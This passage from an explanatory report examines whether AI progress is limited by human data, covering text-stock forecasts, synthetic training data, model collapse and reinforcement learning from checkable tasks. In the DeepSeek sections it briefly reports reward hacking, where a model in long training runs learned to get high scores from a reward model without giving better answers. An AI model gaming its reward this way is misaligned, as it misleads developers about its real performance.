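The best-known attempt to predict when the shortage would begin is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), from Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI. The paper projected demand in two ways. One extrapolated the past growth of training sets, which had reached about 2 trillion words and were doubling roughly every 16 months. The other applied the square-root rule to forecasts of computing power.

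The researchers estimated supply separately for high-quality text and text of any kind. For high-quality text, they counted books, scientific papers and public computer code. For example, about 170 million papers of 6,000 words each come to 1 trillion words. They assumed these three sources would make up 30 to 50 percent of a good training set, with selected web pages and news among the rest, and so estimated a total of about 9 trillion words. For all text, they combined five rough methods, such as multiplying the number of internet users by the words each one writes in a year. The results ranged over a factor of 1,000, and the researchers trusted the highest figures least.

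Two years later, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, published a revision.

| Forecast | Text counted | Estimated stock | Stock fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | High-quality text | 4.6 to 17 trillion words | 2023 to 2027 |
| 2022 | All text | 70 to 70,000 trillion words | 2030 to 2050 |
| 2024 | Usable public text, allowing for repetition | 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens | 2026 to 2032 |

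At about 0.8 English words per token, the central estimate for high-quality text rose from roughly 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion in two years. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. They had also found that models could be trained on the same text several times without much loss, which raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. The stock therefore depends on what developers know how to use as well as on how much people have written.

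The date when the text runs out also depends on how developers spend their computing power. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations to train. Villalobos and colleagues calculated a similar limit, 5 × 10²⁸, and expected developers to reach it in 2028. But many developers train smaller models on more text than the rule recommends, because smaller models cost less to run. If developers used five times the recommended text, the stock would last until 2027, and if they used a hundred times, it would last only until 2025. The smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, 3,000 times what the rule recommends.

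The opposite approach, making models larger while the amount of text stays the same, could bring gains equivalent to those from up to another hundredfold increase in computing power. After that, the third term of the scaling law would dominate, and progress by this route would level off.

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues warned that AI progress might slow unless developers found new sources of data or learned to use data much more efficiently. They did not forecast that AI would stop improving. In 2024 they named three ways forward: synthetic data, learning from other media such as images, and greater data efficiency. They reasoned that a shortage would draw money into this research, and wrote that "we expect such efforts to succeed".

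### "Peak data"

The warning became famous in December 2024, when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, spoke at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. According to CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he said that computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet". He called data "the fossil fuel of AI", said the field had reached "peak data", and concluded that pre-training as people knew it would "unquestionably end".

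Sutskever concluded that AI development would change methods rather than halt. He thought existing data could still take AI further, according to a report of the talk reproduced by Low (2024). McKay reported in *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* that Sutskever expected later systems to reason and act more independently.

### How much text models use now

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often publish the size of their training sets. The online *synthetic pretraining tracker* lists many of these sizes up to February 2026, and the technical reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) give later figures.

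| Model | Released | Training tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40 trillion | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | 36 trillion | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
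| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | *Motif 3* |

The largest of these training sets is about an eighth the size of the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens. The comparison is rough because some of the training tokens are repeated text, generated text or images, and the leading closed models may have trained on more. The 2024 estimate of the stock is also uncertain by a factor of ten, but no newer one seems to have replaced it, and studies of data-limited training still cited it in 2026.

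None of the 2026 figures exceeds the 40 trillion tokens of Llama 4 Scout. A shortage of good text could explain this, but so could developers choosing to use more computing power for later stages of training.

### Reading the same text again

The easiest response to a shortage is to train on the same text more than once. Each pass is called an epoch. According to the summary in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating text for up to four epochs was nearly as good as using fresh text for their models, and that the gains from more epochs shrank quickly.

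Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the loss of value more precisely. Suppose a model trains on U different tokens, repeated until it has read D in total, and reaches the same loss as a model that read U_eq fresh tokens once. The average value of a repeated token is then

η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U).

For example, four passes over 100 billion tokens make 400 billion training tokens. If the result matches one pass over 310 billion fresh tokens, η is 210/300, so a repeated token was worth 0.7 of a fresh one on average. In the experiments, which used models of 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average worth of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. This gives between five and six epochs at 20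 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300.

A fixed collection of text also limited the size of model worth training. With 500 million different tokens, the run predicted to perform best trained a model of 164 million parameters for 5.3 epochs, or passes through the text. Using more computing power than that made the model worse, whether it went into more parameters or more epochs.

However, Chai and Xiong used only one training recipe, and a better one can raise the limit. Kim and colleagues gave models only 200 million tokens of web text but as much computing power as they could use. Under the usual recipe, the models eventually memorised their training text and became worse at predicting new text. The researchers then strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights like the one in AlphaGo Zero's loss, to as much as 30 times the standard setting. They also averaged the predictions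 of several separately trained models. They estimated that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best loss this approach could reach.

Running many models and averaging their outputs takes a lot of computation, but a single model trained to copy eight others, a technique called distillation, kept 83 percent of the improvement. The experiments used less than a ten-thousandth of the text that goes into a current model, so the fivefold saving at full scale is an extrapolation. If it holds, and demand keeps doubling every year, it would postpone the shortage by a little over two years.

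Masked diffusion models can reuse training text far more times than autoregressive language models can. They learn to fill in words hidden at random, so the task changes somewhat with each pass through the text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* reported that repeated text remained almost as good as fresh text for up to 100 passes. These models need much more computing power to train, which has kept most developers from adopting them.

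### Rewriting and generating text

Developers can also have a model write new training text, an approach that Microsoft's Phi models made well known. Phi-1.5 (2023), a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained mostly on textbooks written by another model, matched the scores of much larger models. According to *It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the French company PleIAs and several universities, later Phi models again included selected web pages because text from one template was too uniform. In Phi-4 (December 2024), synthetic text made up 40 percent of the training mixture and rewritten web pages another 15 percent.

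The Phi results didn't show how much of the benefit came from the synthetic text, because the models differed from their competitors in other ways. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison at Meta of more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. The researchers used a small language model to rephrase web pages or write new textbook chapters from outlines, then trained otherwise identical models on different data mixtures.

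Training on rephrased pages alone was no better than training on ordinary web text, and training on textbooks alone was notably worse. But when the training set was large, a mixture of one-third rephrased pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rewriting the pages with a model larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't reliably help.

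Estimates of the best proportion of synthetic text in training data differ. Kang and colleagues found that about 30 percent worked best for rephrased text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tried shares from 10 to 90 percent and reported gains at every level. The benchmark score was highest at 60 to 80 percent, where it reached 16.8, compared with 13.8 without synthetic text. The recipe still included original web pages, which preserved common-sense reasoning and variety of language. The disagreement may come partly from how performance was measured, since a model can improve on question-and-answer tests without predicting ordinary web text any better. But *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that adding rephrased text also reduced the loss on the original kind of web text.

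Kang and colleagues had plenty of real text to train on, but Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, tested training with too little. They gave most of their models only a tenth of the text that the 20-token rule recommends. Their method, SynPro, trains a model until it stops improving, then has a second model rewrite the same documents in new ways. For instance, a sentence about the origin of a forecasting technique becomes a question and its answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the second model for writing clearly, staying faithful to the source, and producing text that the first model can still learn from. SynPro then adds the new text to the old and repeats the cycle.

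The largest model had 2 billion parameters and 4 billion tokens of web text.

| Training text | Average score on nine tests | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens, repeated | 54.5% | 21.8 billion tokens |
| 4 billion tokens, repeated and rewritten by SynPro | 58.6% | 73.9 billion tokens |
| 69.9 billion fresh tokens | 57.8% | 69.9 billion tokens |

Rewriting therefore gave 3.4 times the benefit of repetition alone here, and between 3.4 and 8.6 times across the five settings that Yu and Xiong tested. The faithfulness reward mattered a lot. Without any of this training, the rewriter's question-and-answer texts matched their sources only 35 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the finished version.

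However, the rewriter was a language model that had already learned from far more than 4 billion tokens. Yu and Xiong tried to stop it from adding facts, but it had learned language from that larger body of human text. Although the experiment does not show that a few billion tokens would have been enough from the start, it shows that developers with a competent model can get much more from a given collection of documents.

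*It's All Training* went furthest in training on generated text. Its training set, SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion tokens that language models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few smaller sources. A 600-million-parameter model trained only on SYNTH scored at least 11 points higher on average than identical models trained on Wikipedia or on educational documents, even after those models had extra training in answering questions. It came within 5 points of the Qwen3 model of the same size on multiple-choice tests and within 1 point on open-ended ones, after far less training. But it did much worse on tests of broad knowledge of the web, because the source articles lacked that knowledge. The models that wrote SYNTH had also learned to write from human text.

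Commercial developers now generate training text on a very large scale. Meta used no text from other language models to pre-train Llama 3.1 in 2024. The American company Arcee later trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens. A supplier generated more than 8 trillion tokens for the model, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

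### Images, speech and private messages

Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the internet held between 8 and 23 trillion images. If each is worth 30 tokens of text, the conversion they used in 2024, images add 240 to 690 trillion tokens, about as much as the whole stock of usable text. It is less clear how much a model learns about language, mathematics or history from photographs. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion mixed image and text tokens, on top of the 15.5 trillion that its predecessor had used. This shows that a developer can use images at that scale, but not how far images can replace text.

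Speech adds little to the stock. According to the 2022 estimate, the videos uploaded to YouTube each year contain between 130 billion and 1.3 trillion spoken words. Even the higher figure is less than 2 trillion tokens, under 1 percent of the estimated stock.

Private text is a larger reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that closed social media platforms and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion tokens, which could triple the supply from the public web. With demand doubling every year, however, tripling the supply would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half. They also thought developers were unlikely to use much of this text, because training on people's messages would seriously violate their privacy, the quality is lower, and the text is split among rival companies.

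### Model collapse

One objection to training on generated text is that models will gradually get worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found this decline, called model collapse, when each generation of models was trained on the previous generation's output instead of real data. Rare material disappeared first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the real data alongside the generated data avoids the decline.

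A simple example shows why this makes such a difference. Suppose a training set contains 100 different documents, and a crude model can only copy documents from it at random. The model writes 100 documents, which become the next model's entire training set. Some originals get copied several times and others not at all, and a document that drops out can never return. On average, 63 different documents remain after the first generation, 47 after the second, and about 16 after the tenth. It takes about 200 generations on average for every document to be a copy of the same original.

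Now suppose that each generation adds its 100 documents to the training set and throws nothing away. All the originals remain, and each new batch matters less, because the first makes up half of the collection, the second a third, and the third a quarter. If 10 of the original documents concern some rare topic, the variance of that topic's share grows to at most about

(0.1 × 0.9/100) × (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 0.00058.

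The sum in the second bracket approaches 0.645, so the topic's share typically ends up within about 2.4 percentage points of its original 10 percent, no matter how many generations follow. When each generation replaces the last, the topic eventually fills the entire training set or disappears from it.

The example leaves out that real models can combine ideas in new ways and also introduce errors. But current practice is much closer to the second setup, because developers keep their older human text and add generated text to it. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaProof also kept real data in their training. Yu and Xiong tested a version of SynPro that discarded earlier batches of synthetic text while keeping the web pages. That version closed 57 percent of the gap between repeated and fresh text, compared with 79 percent when they kept every batch.

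The web is harder to control, because new pages increasingly contain unlabelled machine-written text. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced and templated pages for this reason. Such filters will miss some generated text, and a developer can't use only old pages if the model has to know about recent events.

Kang and colleagues found no decline from training on rephrased text at the scales they studied, but mixtures with model-written textbooks showed patterns that the theory of model collapse predicts. They tested only one generation, so their results can't rule out a slow decline over many generations. Rephrasing is probably safer because each rephrased text is based on a page that a person wrote.

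### Scarcity and continued progress

Human text did become scarce in some respects. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports acute shortages of non-English text, good code, and text on mathematics and medicine. Developers have also rephrased trillions of tokens, which suggests that they can't easily find more pages of the quality they want. But known training sets are still much smaller than the estimated stock of public text, so the internet as a whole has not run out. In 2024, several models were trained on more than the 10 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues had first estimated as the entire high-quality stock, partly because developers had better ways of selecting web pages.

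Pre-training was still producing large gains well after Sutskever's talk. DeepSeek tested the base models of V3.2 and V4-Pro, the versions that exist before most later training, under the same conditions. From V3.2 to V4-Pro, the score rose from 28.3 to 55.2 percent on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, and from 65.5 to 73.5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test. Mathematics improved less, from 60.5 to 64.5 on the MATH test, and the score on one of the two coding tests fell. V4-Pro had more than twice as many parameters, more training text and a better design, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helped most.

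Other developers also continued to expand pre-training. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.78 trillion parameters, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes the company's argument that open models had fallen behind because their developers had neglected pre-training. Much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning, which follows pre-training and needs far less human text.

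Language models have partly escaped the need for more human text. Developers can get several times as much training value from each page by repeating it, using better training methods and having models rewrite it, but people still write the original pages, and the models that rewrite them are trained on human writing.

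## Language models that learn from checkable tasks

After pre-training alone, a language model can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers used to fix this with two more kinds of human data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that people wrote, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. If answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is usually 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a one-point lead gives A a 73 percent chance of being preferred. The language model then learns to write answers that get high scores.

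Both methods need people who can solve or judge the problems, and such people become rarer as the problems get harder. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote that success in reasoning had depended heavily on human demonstrations, which were slow to collect, and that a model that copies human reasoning can't discover anything better. They worked at the Chinese company DeepSeek and, like Feigenbaum, were proposing another method.

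### How the training works

Their alternative is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which uses a verifier in place of human ratings. DeepSeek's version repeats these steps:

1. Take a problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests.
2. Have the model write several solutions, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Let a program check each final answer and give it a reward r of 1 or 0.
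4. Compare each reward with the rest of the group by computing A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation).
5. Adjust the model so that solutions with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

Suppose the model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, and it writes four solutions. Fifty of the numbers are divisible by 2, twenty by 5 and ten by both, so the correct answer is 100 − 50 − 20 + 10 = 40.

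| Final answer | What the solution does | Reward | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Counts correctly | 1 | +1.73 |
| 30 | Subtracts the multiples of 10 twice | 0 | −0.58 |
| 60 | Counts the numbers that are divisible by 2 or 5 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 50 | Ignores the multiples of 5 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives the values in the last column. If three of the four had been right, each correct solution would have received only +0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every A is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

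Every word of a solution gets the same A, so a faulty step that precedes a correct answer also becomes more likely. Such errors tend to average out over many problems, because sound steps lead to correct answers more often. DeepSeek also limits how much one update can change a probability, and penalises the model for drifting from a recent copy of itself.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek tried this on a model that had only been pre-trained, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model saw no human-written solutions after pre-training. According to the group's longer report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and solutions earned a second reward if they kept the reasoning and the final answer in their proper places.

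The main test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number. On the 2024 problems, R1-Zero's single-attempt success rate rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, far above the average contestant's score. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 percent. The solutions also grew much longer because the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. No example in this stage had shown it how to do so.

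People still supplied most of the problems. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data included about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of them generated by programs. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check. A reward model would have allowed a wider choice of tasks, but DeepSeek had found that in long training runs the model being trained learns to get high scores from it without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

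R1-Zero was unpleasant to read. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution, and it was weak at writing and at general questions. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore brought human-curated data back:

- R1-Zero wrote solutions to thousands of problems, and programs kept those that were correct and readable.
- Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style.
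- A language model rewrote more solutions in the same style, and people checked the results.

These examples, which DeepSeek calls cold-start data, came first in a series of four training stages.

| Version | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 after cold-start examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
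| R1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 after a wider set of examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Released R1, after more reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The version trained on the edited examples followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME, a loss that later training stages made up. DeepSeek said it added the examples mainly to give users a better product. A reward for using one language consistently also made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people preferred the result. Human examples thus helped make R1's answers usable but did little for its mathematics.

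### Absolute Zero: the model writes its own problems

R1-Zero used no human-written solutions at this stage, but it still used human-written problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) predicted that writing enough good problems might soon become unsustainable, citing the forecasts of a text shortage. In their method, one model sets the tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code, does the checking.

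Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden. Take a program that reverses a list and then drops its first item. Given the input [3, 1, 2], it returns [1, 3]. This can become three kinds of task:

- **Deduction:** the model sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** it sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that fits. The interpreter runs the program on the proposed input, so [3, 1, 7] also counts as correct.
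- **Induction:** it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Further pairs, which it hasn't seen, test the result.

Before accepting a task, the system runs the program twice to confirm that it works and gives the same output both times. It also rejects programs that use certain risky software packages.

The model earns a reward for setting itself tasks that are hard but solvable. The reward is 1 minus the share of attempts in which it solves the task, except that a task it never solves earns nothing. A task solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one solved in seven of eight earns 0.125. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and said that the model could have started without it.

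Absolute Zero trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, raising its average score on standard programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems selected by people, scored 48.6. On mathematics alone, the Absolute Zero model scored 39.1, against 45.8 for a model that had trained on 484,000 problems. Larger models gained more, with an increase of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. With Meta's Llama 3.1, however, the method added only 3.2 points, while training on human-curated problems added 4.5.

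"Zero data" in these papers means no new human data after pre-training. The Qwen models had already learned from trillions of tokens of mostly human text, including code and mathematics. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, started from random weights. Nobody has shown that a language model with random weights could start the Absolute Zero loop, and such a model would have great difficulty writing even one valid program.

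### Voting, plateaus and a few human examples

An interpreter can check only tasks that come down to running code. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses two copies of a model. The Challenger writes questions, the Solver answers each several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If a share p of the answers agrees with the majority, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for repeating itself. Before the penalty, the reward is highest when half the answers agree and zero when all of them do. This training raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pre-trained model, by 6.49 points on mathematics and 7.54 on general reasoning.

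Majority voting is a weak verifier. If the Solver makes the same mistake most of the time, training makes that mistake more common. The Challenger is also rewarded most for questions on which the Solver's answers vary, so the majority answer is less reliable on those questions.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* that Absolute Zero and R-Zero often stop improving early and may then get worse. They attributed this to the model reinforcing its own errors and to its questions becoming more alike because nothing new enters the loop. Their method, R-Few, shows the Challenger up to five human-curated examples at a time and trains the Solver on a mixture of human and generated questions. The examples come from a collection of 232,000 questions found on the web.

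| Training after pre-training | Share of human collection used | Average, 4-billion-parameter model | Average, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few | 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few | 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 100% | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger model did as well with 5% of the human questions as with all of them, while the smaller model still did clearly better with the full collection. A few human-made positions had similarly helped KataGo.

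Plateaus vary with the task and the method. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to search for information, gained little or nothing after its second round. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, was still improving in its fifth and final round. None of these experiments approached the scale of AlphaGo Zero's training, which ran for millions of games, so they don't establish where such loops must stop improving.

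### Long documents and open-ended writing

A model that can't yet reason reliably about long documents can't be trusted to write good questions about them. *LONGZERO* (Wan and Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by having the model write the questions and answers before the documents. The model first writes a short list of facts about an invented world, with questions and answers that depend on several of those facts. It then expands the facts into eight long documents, adding similar but irrelevant facts as distractions. A program checks that the answer still appears in the long text.

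The model then keeps only the questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, since the others would give every solution an A of 0. For one model, about 18 percent of the questions passed this filter. After training, its average on five tests with real documents rose from 54.7 to 57.4, slightly more than when it trained on questions written by a model about a hundred times larger. A second model improved only from 44.6 to 45.7. Part of the training also used text formats and common nouns from a public dataset, so even this method did not strictly use "zero data".

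Essays, advice and stories have no correct answer to check. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, added a third model, the Judge, which scores the Solver's answers. A fixed Judge stops being useful once the Solver's answers are all good enough to get similar scores, so J-Zero trains the Judge as well. It needs pairs of answers in which one is probably better, and gets them in two ways without asking a person:

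- The Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's, because only the Solver has practised answering.
- An answer built by splitting the task into parts should beat one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions by having Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, compare the answers. Its judgments matched the first assumption in 88 percent of pairs at the start and about 66 percent later, as the tasks got harder. They matched the second in only 21 percent of pairs in the first round, when the Solver couldn't yet handle the parts, but in 70 to 80 percent near the end.

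With the 4-billion-parameter model, J-Zero improved through all ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked in the second. J-Zero's average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tests. The open-ended score reached only 16.4 when the Judge was frozen. However, other language models mark the open-ended tests, so a higher score means that AI judges rate the answers more highly, and people might disagree. The Judge also started as an existing reward model, trained on preferences that both people and AI had helped select. J-Zero therefore built on existing human judgements, though it added no new ones. Its score on one creative-writing test remained very low, rising from 0.9 to 2.2 percent.

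### Does the training add ability?

R1-Zero's rise on AIME could mean that it learned to solve new problems, or that it learned to solve more reliably the problems it could already solve occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguished these possibilities using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success in one attempt is q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

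Suppose a test has two problems, and before training a model solves the first in 5 percent of attempts and the second in 2 percent. Its average success rate on a single attempt, called pass@1, is 3.5 percent. With 256 attempts at each problem, it almost certainly solves both at least once, and pass@256 is 99.7 percent. If training raises the first rate to 90 percent but lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45 percent but pass@256 falls to 50 percent.

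Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models, the versions before this training, solved more when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain the result. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in a school mathematics set, and found valid reasoning for 24. In programming, a lucky guess is also unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

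"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation from a stronger model did widen that range. The conclusion covered only the methods of the time, and the paper proposed longer training and practice over many steps as ways to go further. Zhao and several coauthors also worked on Absolute Zero.

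DeepSeek's account partly fits this view. DeepSeek wrote that its base model had seen many worked solutions during pre-training, and that reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. Some web pages in the pre-training data contained answers by OpenAI's models.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), at the chip company NVIDIA, replied within weeks with *ProRL*. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model for over 2,000 steps on a broad mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model had failed in every attempt. Its range widened most where the starting model had been weak, and little where it was already strong. This contradicts any claim that reinforcement learning can never extend a model's range, but it doesn't contradict the finding that ordinary, shorter training usually fails to do so.

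Newer evidence from Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, points to the reason. They noted that a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because every attempt gets a reward of 0, yet it would have to learn from these problems to extend its range. They tested each model with 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of its ability, had a teacher model write solutions to 20 problems near that edge, and then applied reinforcement learning. They ran this cycle three times. Across five small models, average pass@256 on mathematics tests rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5.

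A few well-chosen examples can therefore help a model learn to solve problems that it can't solve through trial and error alone, as human replays did in StarCraft. But the examples came from a teacher model, which supports Yue and colleagues' point that new solution methods have to come from an outside source, though that source didn't have to be a person.

The distinction between adding ability and bringing out existing ability also becomes less clear in long tasks. A base model that gets each of ten steps right 20 percent of the time would finish about once in ten million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost never include a success. If practice on shorter tasks raises its success at each step to 90 percent, it finishes about a third of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but for practical purposes its ability to do the whole task is new.

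Language models no longer need human-written solutions to improve at mathematics and programming after pre-training. This is only a partial escape from human-generated data, because the pre-training text contains many such solutions and the best results have come from models also trained on problems people wrote.

### AI feedback in place of human ratings

In 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic also replaced many human ratings with a model's judgements. Their method, *Constitutional AI*, uses a short list of written principles. The model first answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one principle, rewrites it, and learns to imitate the improved version. It then writes pairs of answers, and a model chooses which answer in each pair better fits a principle. These choices train the reward model in place of people's ratings of harmfulness. People still wrote the principles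 and rated how helpful answers were.

Using a model to judge responses against written principles changes the kind of human input more than it removes it. A human rater has to judge each new pair of responses, but a model can apply the same page of principles to a million comparisons. The judging model also relies on the meanings of words like "harmful", which it learned from human text and, usually, earlier human feedback.

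DeepSeek used a similar method to teach R1 to be helpful. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, followed written instructions to compare two answers for correctness, relevance and conciseness. It judged every pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference and used them to train a reward model. It used rewards of this kind in only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. For tasks without a reliable reward, it went back to having people write or correct examples.

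### What laboratories still buy from people

The market for human data remained large. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had taken in more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million for its rival Scale AI. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce such data, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. At those rates, contractors work nearly 18,000 hours a day, equivalent to about 2,200 full-time jobs. Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion, five times its February valuation.

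Mercor grew after DeepSeek published R1-Zero, so checkable tasks evidently did not end the demand for experts. They may have increased it, since somebody has to write hard problems, tests and marking schemes. A marking scheme turns an open-ended task, such as drafting a contract, into a list of points that a model can check one by one. A lawyer writing such a scheme has to state what makes a contract good, which is close to what Feigenbaum's engineers asked of their lung specialist.

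The spending shows that laboratories expect expert data to be worth its price, but not that their models would stop improving without it. A company in a close race may pay a great deal to gain a few months, even if a cheaper substitute is coming. Some of the money also pays for testing models rather than training them. A data bottleneck depends on whether each further improvement takes more or fewer hours of expert work, which revenue doesn't measure.

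### Freelance work as a test

If progress depended entirely on automatic checking, models should have improved much less at work that only people can judge. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on such work, using real freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation and game design. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would find each result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded in 2.5 percent of projects.

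Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

The lack of an automatic checker therefore didn't prevent rapid progress, but we can't tell from the scores what caused it. Skills from checkable tasks may carry over, since an agent that has learned to write and test programs can also use design software. AI judges, expert-written marking schemes and better pre-training may also have helped. Training now depends only partly on human judgement, but the index still depends on it because success there means satisfying a client.

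## Why generated data worked in some cases and not in others

When a language model practises on problems it wrote itself, an obvious objection is that it can't learn anything from its own output that it didn't already contain. A theorem called the data-processing inequality supports this. In plain words, nothing that someone computes from a set of data can hold more information about the world than the data did. Let W be a fact about the world, X the data, and Y anything computed from X alone. Then

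I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X),

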